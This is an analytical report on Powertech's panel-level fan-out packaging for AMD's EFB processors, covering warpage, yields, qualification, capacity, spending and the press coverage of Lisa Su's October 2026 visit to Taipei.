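These counts ignore margins and allow staggered rows on the wafer. Except for the largest size, they agree with Fang's estimate of three to five times. They also help explain why panels offered so little benefit for small chips, which waste hardly any space at the edge of a wafer.

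ASE has made a similar comparison that includes margins. According to *The Opportunities And Challenges Of FOPLP Technology*, a Semiconductor Engineering article about ASE's work, a wafer holds nine interposers of 60 by 70 millimetres, and a panel 300 millimetres square holds 16. The panel holds 1.78 times as many interposers on 1.27 times the area. Twenty would fit in theory, but five columns of 60 millimetres would take up the panel's full width and leave no room for cuts.

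TrendForce says Powertech's panel holds 45 to 90 units, depending on package size. The 49 modules in the example are near the bottom of that range, probably because they are about the largest packages Powertech's equipment can handle. According to Brown, the equipment can handle packages up to five times the size of a reticle field, the largest area a standard chip lithography machine exposes at once. A reticle field is 26 by 33 millimetres, so the largest package would be 4,290 square millimetres, or about 65 by 66 millimetres. The panel fits 49 modules of that size, or a few less with generous margins. A panel of 90 units could have nine columns of ten, with each unit at most 56 by 51 millimetres.

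A finished package can be much larger than the module inside it, and only the module takes up space on the panel. ASE (2023) announced a package of 70 by 78 millimetres that contains two bridge modules, each 47 by 31 millimetres. The panel has room for 160 of these modules, enough for 80 packages, but would fit only 42 pieces the size of the finished package.

AMD hasn't published the size of the module in Venice. Chips and Cheese's estimates for the eight compute dies and two I/O dies add up to about 2,000 square millimetres of silicon. If all ten dies share one module and fill about 80% of it, the module would be roughly 50 millimetres square. A panel would then hold between 81 and 100 modules, depending on the margins, and that is close to the top of the reported range.

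Shilov (2026) reported in *TSMC says panel packaging won't replace CoWoS anytime soon* that TSMC still prefers wafers for the largest future processors. A wafer holds fewer modules than a panel, but packagers know much better how to process wafers.

### Why large panels are hard to process

The most obvious difficulty is warpage, or bending caused by heat, which also affects EFB's moulded layer. Hsu's article in Chip Scale Review (2020) lists several steps where it occurs, including resin curing, grinding, curing of the RDL's insulating film, and soldering. More RDLs and larger packages make it worse.

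The size of the panel matters too. If a sheet bends evenly, its bow (the height of the middle above the edges) is approximately

bow = L² ÷ 8R

where L is the distance across the sheet and R is the radius of the curve. A wafer is 300 millimetres across, and Powertech's panel is 725 millimetres from corner to corner. With the same materials and the same curvature, the panel's bow would be (725 ÷ 300)², or about 5.8 times, as large. Half a millimetre on a wafer would become nearly three millimetres on the panel. That is enough to stop a robot from picking it up properly, or to put part of it out of focus in a lithography machine. The starting figure is realistic, since Chip Scale Review (2022) gives an average maximum warpage of 609 micrometres for one die-first fan-out process.

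Powertech's early remedies for warpage were rollers that guide the panel along the conveyor and vacuum chucks that hold it flat during each step. But the stress remains, and the panel can bend again when the vacuum is turned off, so the packager also has to choose resins and carriers that expand at similar rates. Brown reported in April 2026 that Powertech had solved warpage, but in September 吳 still named warpage and yield as hurdles to using panels for high-end AI accelerators. Both could be right if Powertech has solved warpage for particular test products and the industry as a whole hasn't.

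In a die-first process, the dies can also move when the resin hardens around them, and the wiring then misses their contacts. Hsu lists several remedies for this die shift. A stronger adhesive holds the dies in place but can be difficult to remove. The packager can predict the movement and place each die slightly off target, or measure where the dies ended up and adjust the wiring pattern to match. Attaching the dies last avoids the problem because the metal joints hold them.

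Bridges, however, can't be placed last, because they sit inside the resin. In ASE's process, the copper contacts on the bridge may be only 20 micrometres wide, and the holes that must line up with them 10 to 15 micrometres wide. A perfectly centred hole has 2.5 to 5 micrometres to spare on each side. A typical glass panel half a metre wide grows by about 2.5 micrometres for each degree it warms. Aligning the whole panel at once therefore isn't accurate enough, and the packager has to correct the pattern for each module.

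During plating, copper tends to grow faster near the panel's edges, because the electric current usually enters there and the thin starting layer of metal resists its flow towards the middle. The middle of Powertech's panel is about 255 millimetres from the nearest edge, compared with 150 on a wafer. Shields in the plating bath can even out the current. Grinding later levels the pillars, but the thin lines of an RDL must already be the right thickness when they leave the bath.

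The coating step is also different for panels. On a wafer, the machine drops liquid resin in the middle and spins the disc to spread it. This doesn't work well on a large rectangle, so ASE switched to slit coating, in which a long nozzle passes over the panel and lays down a film. ASE also had to adjust the materials.

Fine lines then have to come out correctly over the entire area. The modules are often larger than a single lithography exposure, so the packager has to stitch several exposures together or draw the pattern directly with a laser. Laser drawing needs no mask, and software can adjust the pattern for bridges that have moved. In 2020 Hsu still required packages to fit within a single reticle.

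Bridges make this problem much easier, and may be the reason panels became practical for AI chips. ASE estimates that an RDL without bridges may need eight layers for HBM4, six of them with lines and gaps of two micrometres. With bridges, the finest wiring is on the silicon, and lines of five micrometres are enough for the RDL. LaPedus reports in *ASE Launches Panel-Level Packaging Line* that ASE's new panel production line uses even wider wiring for bridge packages, with lines of eight micrometres, and lines of two micrometres for the others.

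### Four panel sizes

Chip factories settled on the 300-millimetre wafer long ago, so any equipment maker can design for it. Panels have no such common size. By 2020 an industry standard had narrowed the choice to 510 by 515 and 600 by 600 millimetres, but companies have since added other sizes.

| Panel (mm) | Main users | Area compared with a 300 mm wafer | 70 mm modules, no margins | Bow compared with a wafer at equal curvature |
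|---|---|---|---|---|
| 310 × 310 | TSMC, ASE | 1.4 times | 16 | 2.1 times |
| 510 × 515 | Powertech | 3.7 times | 49 | 5.8 times |
| 600 × 600 | ASE's earlier plan | 5.1 times | 64 | 8.0 times |
| 700 × 700 | Innolux | 6.9 times | 100 | 10.9 times |

The figure of 100 modules for the largest panel is generous, because ten 70-millimetre modules fill its full width. Any margin would reduce the count to 81.

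ASE started with panels 300 millimetres square, then announced a US$200 million investment in a 600-millimetre line, and later went down to 310 millimetres to match TSMC. Wang and Li report that ASE expects this size to become mainstream. TrendForce reported in March 2025 that TSMC had preferred a small panel to one of 515 by 510 millimetres. The small size gives up most of the gain in area, but it is much easier to keep flat.

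Powertech chose a middle panel size that substrate makers already used, and Wang and Li name AMD and Broadcom among the customers that support it. Powertech still needed much of its equipment made to order. Hsu mentions vehicles and overhead transport for moving panels between machines, and a custom loading unit. Other machines came from the chip, display and circuit-board industries and needed adapting.

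The mix of panel sizes reduces the benefit to AMD of having several packagers. A process that works on Powertech's panel won't transfer directly to a 310-millimetre line at ASE, where warpage, plating and coating behave differently, so AMD would have to qualify it again.

### The 90% trial yield

The only public yield figure from this period dates from September 2025. According to TrendForce's *FOPLP Trial Yields Reportedly Reach 90% at Powertech* (2025), Powertech had reached a trial yield of 90% on its panel line after installing new equipment and expected to exceed 95% in 2026. TrendForce cited the Commercial Times, which relied on supply-chain sources. Brown later gave a target of 95% to 98%.

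The 90% figure is hard to judge because neither outlet named the product or explained what counted as a failure. At the time, the line was making power-management chips as well as running customer trials. If the figure includes faulty wiring that Powertech found before attaching any dies, the waste is small, but if it is the share of complete AI modules that worked, one in ten was scrapped along with its processors.

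For expensive chips this can cancel out the savings from using a panel. Suppose the dies in a package cost $1,500 and packaging them on a wafer costs $300, with a yield of 98%. Suppose also that a panel makes the packaging 30% cheaper, or $210. These prices are invented, and the 30% borrows Brown's figure for glass. The cost of each working package is:

(cost of dies + cost of packaging) ÷ yield

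- On a wafer at 98%: $1,800 ÷ 0.98 = $1,837
- On a panel at 90%: $1,710 ÷ 0.90 = $1,900
- On a panel at 95%: $1,710 ÷ 0.95 = $1,800

The panel saves $90 per package, but each spoiled package wastes $1,500 of good dies, which cancels the savings on about 17 others. The panel costs more at a 90% yield and breaks even at about 93%, so an increase from 90% to 95% makes it the cheaper choice for a processor like Venice.

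For a power-management chip, however, the panel is cheaper at the same yields. If the die and the wafer-based packaging cost ten cents each, a working chip costs 20.4 cents from a wafer at 98% yield and 18.9 cents from a panel at 90%. Powertech could therefore profitably package small chips on panels at a yield that AMD would be unlikely to accept.

A customer short of packaging might still accept a somewhat higher cost. Han and Li reported in *Powertech secures full FOPLP bookings ahead of US$1B expansion* that customers had booked all of Powertech's panel capacity by October 2025.

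## Late 2025 to September 2026: qualification by AMD, the Hsinchu plant and its capacity

In May 2026 AMD announced that it had approved Powertech's panel process for a large processor. As of October 2025, no chip company had announced such an approval. By August 2026, Powertech planned to spend NT$70 billion on panel packaging and to begin mass production for AMD around the middle of 2027.

### Orders and spending before AMD's announcement

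Powertech got many of its orders because TSMC was short of advanced packaging capacity. In late 2025 Taiwan's Economic Daily News reported that Nvidia was using most of that capacity and that several large American AI chip companies had turned to Powertech, according to TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Capacity Crunch Reportedly Pushes U.S. AI Chipmakers to Powertech*. Customers had already taken most of Powertech's own advanced packaging capacity for 2026. TrendForce didn't name the companies, but in February 2026 Han and Chen's *AMD and Broadcom back Powertech's FOPLP; monthly revenue to hit NT$3 billion* identified AMD and Broadcom as backers of Powertech's panel process. Broadcom, an American company, helps OpenAI and others design their own AI chips.

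The bookings for 2026 can't have been for mass production of AI processors, because Powertech did not expect to start that until 2027. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that in July 2025 the company expected its panel work to bring in "non-recurring engineering" revenue first. These are fees customers pay to have a package designed and tested before there is a product to sell. Much of the panel capacity for 2026 therefore probably went to trial runs, alongside the small chips the line was already making.

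In January 2026, Han and Kuo reported Powertech's first large spending plan in *Powertech will invest NT$43.3 billion to accelerate FOPLP*. The company raised its capital spending at the end of April, according to Han in *Taiwan OSAT Powertech lifts capex to US$1.6bn, targets AI packaging growth*.

| Date of report | Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | NT$40 billion | The whole company's capital spending in 2026 | TrendForce |
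| January 2026 | NT$43.3 billion | Panel packaging | Han and Kuo |
| Mid-April 2026 | NT$44.3 billion | Three years of spending, mostly on two plants | Brown |
| End of April 2026 | US$1.6 billion (about NT$51 billion) | The company's capital spending | Han |
| August 2026 | NT$70 billion | Panel packaging | TrendForce |

These amounts overlap, so adding them would count some of the money twice. NT$43.3 billion and NT$44.3 billion are so close that they are probably figures for the same plan. If so, the panel budget rose by about 60% between January and August, though the later figure may cover more years.

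Powertech's net profit in the first quarter of 2026 was NT$1.84 billion, by Han's account. At that rate, the NT$70 billion budget equals more than nine years of profit. Companies also pay for factories with loans and with cash set aside for replacing old equipment, so Powertech doesn't need to cover the whole budget from profit. But building on this scale would be risky without firm commitments from customers.

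### AMD's announcement of 21 May 2026

AMD made the project official when it announced investments of more than $10 billion in Taiwan. It called the qualification of "the industry's first 2.5D panel-based EFB interconnect" with Powertech a major milestone. AMD also said it was working with ASE and SPIL to develop and qualify a next-generation version of EFB on round wafers.

The wafer process that AMD described as still in development was the next version, which is why AMD could finish qualifying the newer panel process first, even though SPIL has made bridge packages for years. Venice was already in mass production in May, so some packager must have been joining its dies by then, probably on wafers.

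Five days after AMD's announcement, ASE's *Driving performance, scalability, and efficiency for next-generation compute workloads* (2026) described the company's own automated line for panels of 310 by 310 millimetres. The line can run ASE's own bridge process, but ASE did not present it as part of its EFB work with AMD.

| Packager | Carrier | AMD's announced role | Expected production |
|---|---|---|---|
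| ASE and SPIL | Round wafer | Developing and qualifying the next version of EFB | No date announced |
| Powertech | 510 × 515 mm panel | Has qualified the EFB interconnect | Mid-2027 |
| ASE | 310 × 310 mm panel | None | First half of 2027 |

DIGITIMES reported in July that Tsai expects Powertech to be the first company in the world to mass-produce AI products on panels. Given ASE's schedule, Powertech's lead could be a few months at most, and ASE may start first. Which company is first will depend on what each makes first and whether it counts as an AI product.

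The press read AMD's announcement as a move away from TSMC. DIGITIMES's *AMD backs Taiwan EFB packaging chain to cut CoWoS reliance* described a separate AI chip supply chain that would not use CoWoS. Su was more cautious at a briefing in Taipei the next day. She called CoWoS a great technology and said EFB was still early in its development, according to the Taipei Times. She said AMD would pay for capacity in both and divide its orders according to demand. Su also gave cost as a reason for looking beyond CoWoS, so AMD might want EFB even if TSMC had spare capacity.

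### What qualification proves

AMD has not published its qualification tests, but tests of new packages usually follow a common pattern. The packager builds several batches of test packages, and engineers age them artificially. They might cycle some between −40°C and 125°C several hundred times, which strains the joints between silicon, resin and copper because these materials expand by different amounts. Other samples spend days in hot, humid air or weeks in an oven. The engineers then check every electrical connection and cut some packages open to look for cracks.

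The samples are small. A widely used rule calls for 77 packages from each of three batches, with no failures among the 231. If a share p of all packages would fail the test, the chance that the whole sample passes is:

(1 − p)²³¹

For p = 1%, this comes to about 0.1, so a process with a 1% failure rate would pass about one time in ten. A much worse process would almost never pass, so passing is good evidence that the design and materials will last.

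Qualification is much weaker evidence of yield than of durability. The packager tests packages first and sends only working ones to the chamber, which excludes any with broken wiring. A line that scrapped one package in five could still pass if the other four were durable. Powertech's reported trial yield of 90% is therefore a separate measure from the qualification AMD announced, and AMD would need good results on both.

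AMD said it had qualified an "interconnect", the structure that joins the dies, but did not claim to have qualified a finished processor or the production line. Five weeks earlier, Brown had written that "full customer qualification" would come by the end of 2026. These statements can both be correct if AMD approved the structure first and left the complete product for later, or if Brown meant other customers. The first explanation seems more likely, since Powertech still expected to need about a year before mass production.

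After a qualification of this kind, Powertech still has to repeat the tests with real processor dies and the final substrate and lid, because these change how the package heats up and bends. It then has to show that newly installed machines give the same results as the ones that made the test packages. Meanwhile, it needs a steady supply of silicon bridges from a foundry, and it has to raise the yield until panels are cheaper than wafers. Raising the yield may be the slowest step, because engineers often learn why packages fail only by making many of them. Each panel also holds dozens of modules, so one badly adjusted plating bath can spoil many at once.

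### From the "first half of 2027" to "mid-2027"

In January 2026 Powertech aimed to start mass production in the first half of 2027, according to Han and Kuo. Wang and Li gave the same target in February, as did Brown in April. By late July Tsai was giving mid-2027. In the same week, the Central News Agency's *力成FOPLP供貨超微明年量產 博通助切入光通訊* (2026) gave only the year and described progress on the AMD project as steady. The target was still mid-2027 after Powertech's third-quarter results in October, according to SETN's *明年EPS上看18元！「這封測大廠」搶搭超微FOPLP列車 目標價奔370元* (2026).

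Han wrote in July that production would begin "by mid-2027", which still meets the earlier target of the first half of the year, and Tsai insisted that the project was on schedule. But the earlier target allowed for a start in January or February, while TrendForce's phrase in August, "around mid-2027", could include July or August. Powertech has probably used up whatever slack it had, perhaps a few months.

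"Mass production" is also a loose term. Companies use it both for the first packages they sell and for a line running near full capacity, which can come a year or more later.

### The P11 plant in Hsinchu

P11, Powertech's main plant for panel packaging, is in Hsinchu. It is most likely the plant that Powertech started building in 2018, because the company designed that one for panels from the beginning, but it could be a later building. In 2021 the government's Invest in Taiwan programme approved a second manufacturing site for Powertech in Hsinchu and upgrades to four existing plants, and the economy ministry expected the project to create more than 2,000 jobs, according to the Taipei Times (2021).

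P12 is a separate building, a former display factory that Powertech bought from the Taiwanese panel maker AUO for NT$6.898 billion, according to LaPedus. Display makers also process large sheets of glass, so some of the building's layout may suit panel packaging. The Taiwanese broadcaster TVBS reported that Powertech plans to use P12 for packaging AI chips on ABF substrates, and for extra panel capacity and research. This suggests that P11 will build the modules on panels and P12 will mount many of them on substrates, though Powertech may divide the work differently.

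In April 2026 Powertech was still enlarging the cleanroom at P11, where the panels are processed, and expected to finish by the middle of the year, according to Brown. It was also installing equipment for large packages. The cleanroom's air is filtered because a single dust particle can break a line a few micrometres wide. Once the cleanroom is ready, the machines still need power, chemicals and months of adjustment, so a year between the end of construction and mass production is reasonable. But that leaves little time to fix a serious problem, particularly with so much custom-made equipment.

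Reports of the plant's capacity also differ. Brown gives a target of 6,000 panels a month but no date for reaching it. TrendForce, drawing on the Taipei Times, reported in August that installed capacity would increase from 1,000 panels a month in 2026 to 5,000 in 2028. Perhaps the building has room for equipment to make 6,000 a month, and Powertech expects to reach 5,000 by 2028. In 2026, the plant had about a sixth to a fifth of its planned capacity installed.

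### Which AMD chip Powertech will package

AMD's announcement leaves some doubt about the product, but the best evidence suggests it is Venice. In the announcement, Tsai linked the panel process to high-volume production of "next-generation processors like 'Venice'". AMD presumably agreed with this statement, since a company normally checks every quotation in its own press release. TrendForce also cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that lists server CPUs among the products Powertech will make on panels.

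However, AMD mentioned Venice in its paragraph about wafers, and promised only more efficient "AI systems" in the one about panels. Tsai's "like" could also mean a different server CPU, such as a successor. DIGITIMES expected ASE and SPIL to overtake Amkor in capacity in 2027 among the packagers taking over server CPU orders, and did not name Powertech. But its report covered processes similar to CoWoS, which run on wafers, so it would naturally leave out a panel line that hadn't started production.

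Other press accounts describe a different sort of chip. The Economic Daily News, as cited by TrendForce, reports that Powertech's PiFO process will enter mass production around mid-2027 for AI chips that combine HBM with ASICs (application-specific integrated circuits, which are designed for one task or customer). This can't be Venice, which has no HBM. It doesn't seem to be an AMD GPU either, because AMD sells its GPUs to many customers and the industry doesn't usually call them ASICs. The description fits Broadcom's business very well. The simplest explanation is that journalists have merged two projects, AMD's server CPU and Broadcom's custom AI chips, which share a plant and a starting date. The press also uses "AI chip" for CPUs that go into AI racks, which adds to the confusion.

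Su's plan to keep using CoWoS suggests that AMD's GPUs will stay at TSMC for now. GPUs would also be a worse first product for a new process, because every failed package would waste several stacks of scarce HBM as well as the processor dies. However, AMD's announcement does not rule out Powertech packaging an Instinct GPU as well, and a GPU with HBM would gain a lot from a large panel.

A third candidate is Zen 7, the generation of AMD CPU cores after the one in Venice. The Commercial Times reported in May that AMD was evaluating Powertech's panels for it, according to TrendForce's *AMD Zen 7 Reportedly Built on TSMC A14 Node* (2026). The compute die would use TSMC's A14 process, and adding up to 224 megabytes of extra cache per die would require a larger package. The newspaper's sources also said Su had visited Powertech during her May trip. But the TSMC factory that seems to match Zen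 7's schedule won't reach mass production until 2028, so Zen 7 can't be the reason for a mid-2027 start, though it could fill the line later.

Venice remains the most likely first product. By mid-2027 it will have been in mass production for more than a year, with other companies doing the packaging. This makes the project less risky for AMD, because problems at Powertech wouldn't stop Venice production altogether. It also means Powertech's packages have to fit the same socket, run at the same speeds and stay within the same temperature limits as the others, so that customers can't tell which processors were packaged on a panel.

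### The Broadcom venture

Powertech has a more formal arrangement with Broadcom, its other large customer for panel-level packaging. On 16 July 2026 Powertech's board approved a joint venture with Broadcom in Singapore, according to CNA's *力成攜博通設新加坡合資公司 砸4億美元攻先進封裝* (2026). CNA reported that Powertech planned to invest US$400 million (about NT$12.9 billion), but Han (2026), in *Powertech and Broadcom expand AI ASIC push with US$400M Singapore FOPLP venture*, gave that amount as the total planned investment. If CNA is right, Broadcom's contribution would be in addition to the US$400 million.

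The venture will use panels to make substrates for advanced packages, according to CNA, while Han described the joint work as developing RDLs. These are probably the same thing, since a stack of RDLs built on a panel can perform much of a substrate's function. The two companies are also working on optical communications, in which light, instead of electricity, carries data in and out of a package.

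Production in Singapore should start around 2028, so the venture won't give AMD extra packages in 2027. It could help later if Broadcom moves some of its work there and leaves more of P11 to AMD. Until then it might reduce AMD's supply, because Powertech has to provide experienced engineers for a second site while trying to get the first one running.

### Bookings and capacity

At an event in August, Tsai announced that AMD and Broadcom had taken Powertech's panel capacity, according to SETN's *AMD、博通大單到手！「這封裝大廠」本益比給到20倍 目標價上看365元*. TrendForce reported that he also said demand was secure through 2030. However, Han (2026) wrote in *AMD, Broadcom book most of Powertech's FOPLP capacity ahead of 2027 ramp* that the two companies had booked "most" of the planned capacity.

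Powertech's line was full in October 2025 but only mostly full ten months later, probably because customers had first booked a small line and were now booking a larger one that Powertech had yet to build. Nearly all of these reports trace back to Tsai, so they do little to corroborate one another. Neither AMD nor Broadcom has confirmed how much capacity it reserved, or whether it has to pay for any it doesn't use.

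With 45 to 90 units on each panel, the monthly capacity works out as follows:

| Stage | Panels a month | At 45 units per panel | At 90 units per panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed in 2026 | 1,000 | 45,000 | 90,000 |
| Planned for 2028 | 5,000 | 225,000 | 450,000 |
| P11 target without a date | 6,000 | 270,000 | 540,000 |

These are upper limits, reached only if every machine runs all month and every package works. A yield of 90% would reduce the 2028 range to between 202,500 and 405,000. Machines also stop for maintenance, and engineers need some panels for experiments.

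Venice probably belongs near the upper end of the range, with at least 81 modules on a panel. Custom AI chips with HBM tend to be larger and would be closer to 45. Suppose AMD gets half of the panels in 2028, with 81 modules on each and a yield of 95%:

2,500 × 81 × 0.95 ≈ 192,000 packages a month

AMD's half share of the line is a guess. If Broadcom has reserved two thirds of the line, the estimate for AMD falls to about 128,000. The split affects the estimate more than any likely difference in yield would.

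The expected revenue also suggests that Powertech will make large, complicated packages, since only these could justify the price per panel. The NT$3 billion a month in Han and Chen's headline almost certainly refers to panel packaging alone, because the whole company took in NT$7.24 billion in February, according to Brown. If it takes 6,000 panels to earn NT$3 billion, each panel brings in NT$500,000, or roughly $15,700, nearly eight times the 2024 worldwide average of about $2,000. At 45 to 90 packages per panel, each package would bring in between $170 and $350.

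### How AMD may be sharing the cost

Su told reporters in May that AMD would "coinvest" with its partners so that capacity would be available from late 2026 through 2029, according to the Taipei Times. AMD has not disclosed how much of its $10 billion will go to Powertech, and Su said in October that the total would increase. Even if AMD paid for the entire NT$70 billion (about $2.2 billion) panel plan, more than three quarters of the $10 billion would go to other companies.

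"Coinvest" could mean several things. AMD might pay for packages in advance and recover the money through lower prices later. This would give Powertech cash when it needs it most, but AMD could lose some of its payment if demand fell. AMD could also buy machines and place them in Powertech's plant, and would then probably have the right to keep Broadcom's work off them. Or AMD could promise to buy a minimum number of packages each year, and Powertech could use the contract to get a bank loan. Such a promise is close to ordinary purchasing, but a company might still count it towards a large "investment" in a press release.

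DIGITIMES's *力成攜博通擴大AI AISC版圖 4億美元合資新加坡FOPLP產線* (2026) reported in July that AMD had recently put money into Powertech's panel line. AMD has not confirmed the payment or its terms, and it has not announced a joint venture like Broadcom's.

Powertech has a strong reason to want such help. If it spreads the $2.2 billion over five years, a common lifetime for packaging equipment in company accounts, the cost is $440 million a year. At 5,000 panels a month, the plant could make 2.7 to 5.4 million packages a year, which puts the cost at about $80 to $160 per package. The true figure is somewhat lower because buildings last much longer than five years. But if the plant ran half full, the cost per package would double and use up nearly all of the estimated revenue before Powertech paid for materials or wages.

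## October 2026: Lisa Su in Taipei and the press reports on Powertech

Lisa Su arrived in Taiwan on 5 October 2026 and spoke to reporters in Taipei the next day. She promised more supply in 2027 and more money for Taiwanese suppliers, but Reuters and Taiwan's Central News Agency (CNA) did not report any remarks from her about Powertech. The claim that AMD was "evaluating" panel-level packaging with Powertech comes from a Chinese article that also got the size of AMD's investment wrong.

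### Whom Su met

The arrival date comes from 凤凰网's *AMD苏姿丰落地中国台湾会见供应链和客户* (2026), an article by the technology site ITHome on a Chinese news portal. On the morning of 6 October, Su held a closed-door meeting with suppliers at the Mandarin Oriental hotel in Taipei, according to 吳, who covered the visit for CNA. She talked with Foxconn chairman Young Liu and senior people from Quanta, Asus and Acer. The broadcaster SETN reported that Liu and Asus chairman Jonney Shih went to the hotel. Su took questions around noon, then left for Hsinchu to see TSMC.

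Most reports came out before the TSMC meeting and describe it as planned. MarketWatch's *AMD's chief executive is planning to invest 'tens of billions'* (2026), published the next day, confirms it took place. By then Su was in Seoul for talks with SK Hynix and Samsung.

| Account | Foxconn | Quanta, Asus, Acer | TSMC | Powertech | Phison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AsiaOne (from Reuters) | Met | Not named | Meeting planned | Not named | Not named |
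| 吳 (CNA) | Met | Met | Meeting planned | Not named | Not named |
| 凤凰网 (from ITHome) | Met | Met | Meeting planned | Named in a passage on packaging | Not named |
| MarketWatch | Met | Not named | Met | Not named | Not named |

Foxconn and Quanta build servers for other companies, while Asus and Acer sell computers under their own names. All four need finished processors, so they come after Powertech in the supply chain. Their meetings with Su are therefore not evidence about who packages AMD's chips.

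None of these accounts mentions Su meeting Powertech in October, but that is only weak evidence that no meeting took place. 吳 gives no full guest list for the hotel meeting and writes that Su would see TSMC "and other" chip companies in Hsinchu, where Powertech has its P11 plant, so she could have met the company privately. DIGITIMES's itinerary for her May trip listed only TSMC, a technology forum, a dinner with suppliers and a summit, yet the Commercial Times's sources said she also visited Powertech.

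### Supply in 2027

Su told reporters that AMD had raised its supply during 2026 and was "going to substantially increase our supply in 2027", as AsiaOne quotes her. She wanted the supply chain to be ready to make more CPUs as well as GPUs. She gave no percentage or number of chips, so it will be possible to check only loosely whether AMD kept the promise.

Other outlets changed the wording. TechSpot's *AMD vows to massively increase AI chip supply in 2027* (2026) cites the Reuters report but adds "massively" and "AI chip" to Su's sentence. 三立新聞網 (SETN) wrote in *記憶體太缺！「她」認證：須提早5年規劃產能* (2026) that AMD planned a large increase in *capacity*, and 凤凰网 used the same word.

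AMD, which has no factories, can increase its supply without new production lines if TSMC gives it a larger share of existing wafers or if more of the finished packages work. According to 吳, Su also asked for new capacity, saying that AMD needed more and that this was one reason for her trip.

Several questions were about wafers. Reuters had reported the week before that TSMC was considering an investment in Texas, and a journalist asked whether TSMC had discussed this with AMD. Su didn't answer directly, but said AMD needed more advanced wafer capacity. 吳 reported that she also praised TSMC's Arizona factory and hoped TSMC would add capacity around the world. AMD may also be looking beyond TSMC, since MarketWatch mentions reports of talks about using Samsung's most advanced manufacturing process.

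Another journalist asked whether AMD and its partners had contingency plans for a conflict in the Taiwan Strait. Su replied that geographic diversity was good for business but that Taiwan was "absolutely critical" to the semiconductor supply chain. The packagers named in AMD's May announcement of its EFB work (ASE, SPIL and Powertech) are all Taiwanese. Hiring Powertech spreads AMD's packaging over more companies but would do little to protect AMD if a conflict stopped shipments from the island.

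### The investment and the planning horizon

CNA asked about the $10 billion (about NT$317.6 billion by 吳's conversion) that AMD had promised in May. Su said the plan was on schedule and that AMD was "increasing that number" because demand kept growing. She didn't give a new total or say how the money would be divided among companies.

*AMD to expand Taiwan supply chain investment as chip demand grows* (2026), from CNA's English service, Focus Taiwan, also reports an increase. MarketWatch, however, wrote that Su was "reiterating" the $10 billion pledge. CNA's version is more reliable on this point because it quotes her English words.

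The MarketWatch headline has a larger figure, "tens of billions", in quotation marks, but the article contains no such quotation and gives only the $10 billion. Perhaps Su used the phrase in Seoul, or an editor inferred it from the news that the sum was rising. The total could eventually rise that high, but the phrase is too poorly supported to use as an estimate of AMD's spending.

Su made her remark about planning when a journalist asked whether AMD might build its own chip factories, as some large technology companies are considering. She said AMD would keep its asset-light model but plan three to five years ahead with its partners so that all the capacity is ready at the same time, 吳 reported.

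The last part of that answer matters most for packaging, because Powertech is spending in 2026 on capacity it expects to have in 2028. A plan covering three to five years at least lets Powertech size the line to a forecast, whereas with only one year of AMD's plans it would have to guess how many packages AMD would want by the time the line was full.

Tsai's claim in August that demand for Powertech's panels was secure through 2030 fits Su's account, because three to five years from October 2026 is late 2029 to late 2031. But a joint forecast is not an order, so AMD could revise it and Powertech would still own the machines.

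CNA reported a horizon of three to five years for AMD's work with foundries and packagers. 三立新聞網's headline made the horizon sound longer and more specific than it was by giving only the upper figure, five years. It also connected that figure to the memory shortage.

### What Su said about packaging

According to 吳, Su called TSMC's CoWoS and advanced packaging critical to AMD's future flagship products. She added that AMD had been exploring packaging innovation across its supply chain and would work more closely with TSMC, and that the industry needed more packaging capacity. 吳's account doesn't mention Powertech, panels or EFB, the packaging technology AMD had promoted in May.

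吳 doesn't say which question Su was answering. 凤凰网 mentions the severe shortage of CoWoS capacity before turning to the same subject, so the question was probably about that shortage.

凤凰网 adds that AMD is actively evaluating various packaging technologies across its supply chain. As an example, it reports that AMD is working with Powertech and other Taiwanese companies to evaluate panel-level packaging "or FinFET"-related technology, with the aim of supplementing the existing supply. The Chinese sentence is a paraphrase without quotation marks, and it doesn't make clear whether the example is Su's or the writer's.

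The two versions are otherwise so similar that they almost certainly describe the same answer. Both mention Su's praise for TSMC, the deeper cooperation, the search across the supply chain and the packaging innovation. Su seems to have answered in English, since 吳 gives some of her phrases in English. She may well have said "exploring", which 吳 translated literally and another journalist as "evaluating".

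There are three possible explanations for the mention of Powertech. A journalist could have mentioned Powertech and panels in the question, and a hurried writer could then have merged the question with the answer. The writer could also have added Powertech as background, since AMD had announced their work together in May. The least likely explanation is that Su did name Powertech and CNA left it out, because a Taiwanese news agency would want to report a remark by AMD's chief executive about a company on the Taiwanese stock exchange.

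### "Evaluating" a process that AMD had already qualified

Taken literally, "evaluating" would mean that AMD was still deciding whether to use Powertech's panels, which doesn't fit AMD's May announcement that it had already qualified the panel-based bridge interconnect with Powertech. It also doesn't fit TrendForce's report that bookings by AMD and Broadcom left no room for other customers in 2027. A chip company might reserve some capacity while it tests a process, but it would be odd to fill a line with orders before deciding whether to use it.

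The word may also have come from the Commercial Times's May report, relayed by TrendForce, that AMD was evaluating the panels for Zen 7. Anyone searching for AMD and Powertech in October could easily have found that report. If the sentence refers to that evaluation, it is compatible with AMD's announcement, because AMD could have qualified the process for one processor while still testing it for the next.

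But 凤凰网 doesn't mention Zen 7, and a loose translation of "exploring" is a simpler explanation. Either way, the October report isn't evidence that the project had gone backwards since May.

### NT$10 billion and "FinFET"

凤凰网 gives AMD's investment in Taiwan as NT$10 billion, or about US$315 million at CNA's exchange rate, which is too low by a factor of almost 32. AMD announced the investment in US dollars in May, and Su also gave the figure in US dollars at her briefing the next day, as reported in Taipei Times' *AMD to promote packaging ecosystem* (2026).

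The error was in the text before ITHome finished editing it. ITHome's editors added a note converting the sum to 2.105 billion yuan, which is correct for NT$10 billion; US$10 billion would have been about 67 billion yuan. So the editors believed the amount was in Taiwanese dollars and had not just mistyped the currency.

Their source may not have named a currency. In Chinese, ten billion is "100億", and a Taiwanese journalist can leave out "US dollars" when local readers already know about the investment. An editor in mainland China who had to fill in the currency could easily have chosen the wrong one.

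"FinFET" is a different kind of mistake. A FinFET is a transistor whose channel, the part that carries the current, stands up from the silicon like a fin. Foundries make transistors, and Powertech is a packager, so AMD would have no reason to evaluate FinFETs with it. The term doesn't suit Venice either, because TSMC's 2-nanometre process uses stacked horizontal sheets instead of fins.

The intended term was probably "fan-out", which sounds like "FinFET" when spoken quickly and fits a sentence about panel-level packaging. It also appears in the names of Powertech's technology (fan-out panel-level packaging) and AMD's (elevated fanout bridge). Speech-recognition software could have made this mistake, as could a journalist who had heard of FinFETs but not of fan-out.

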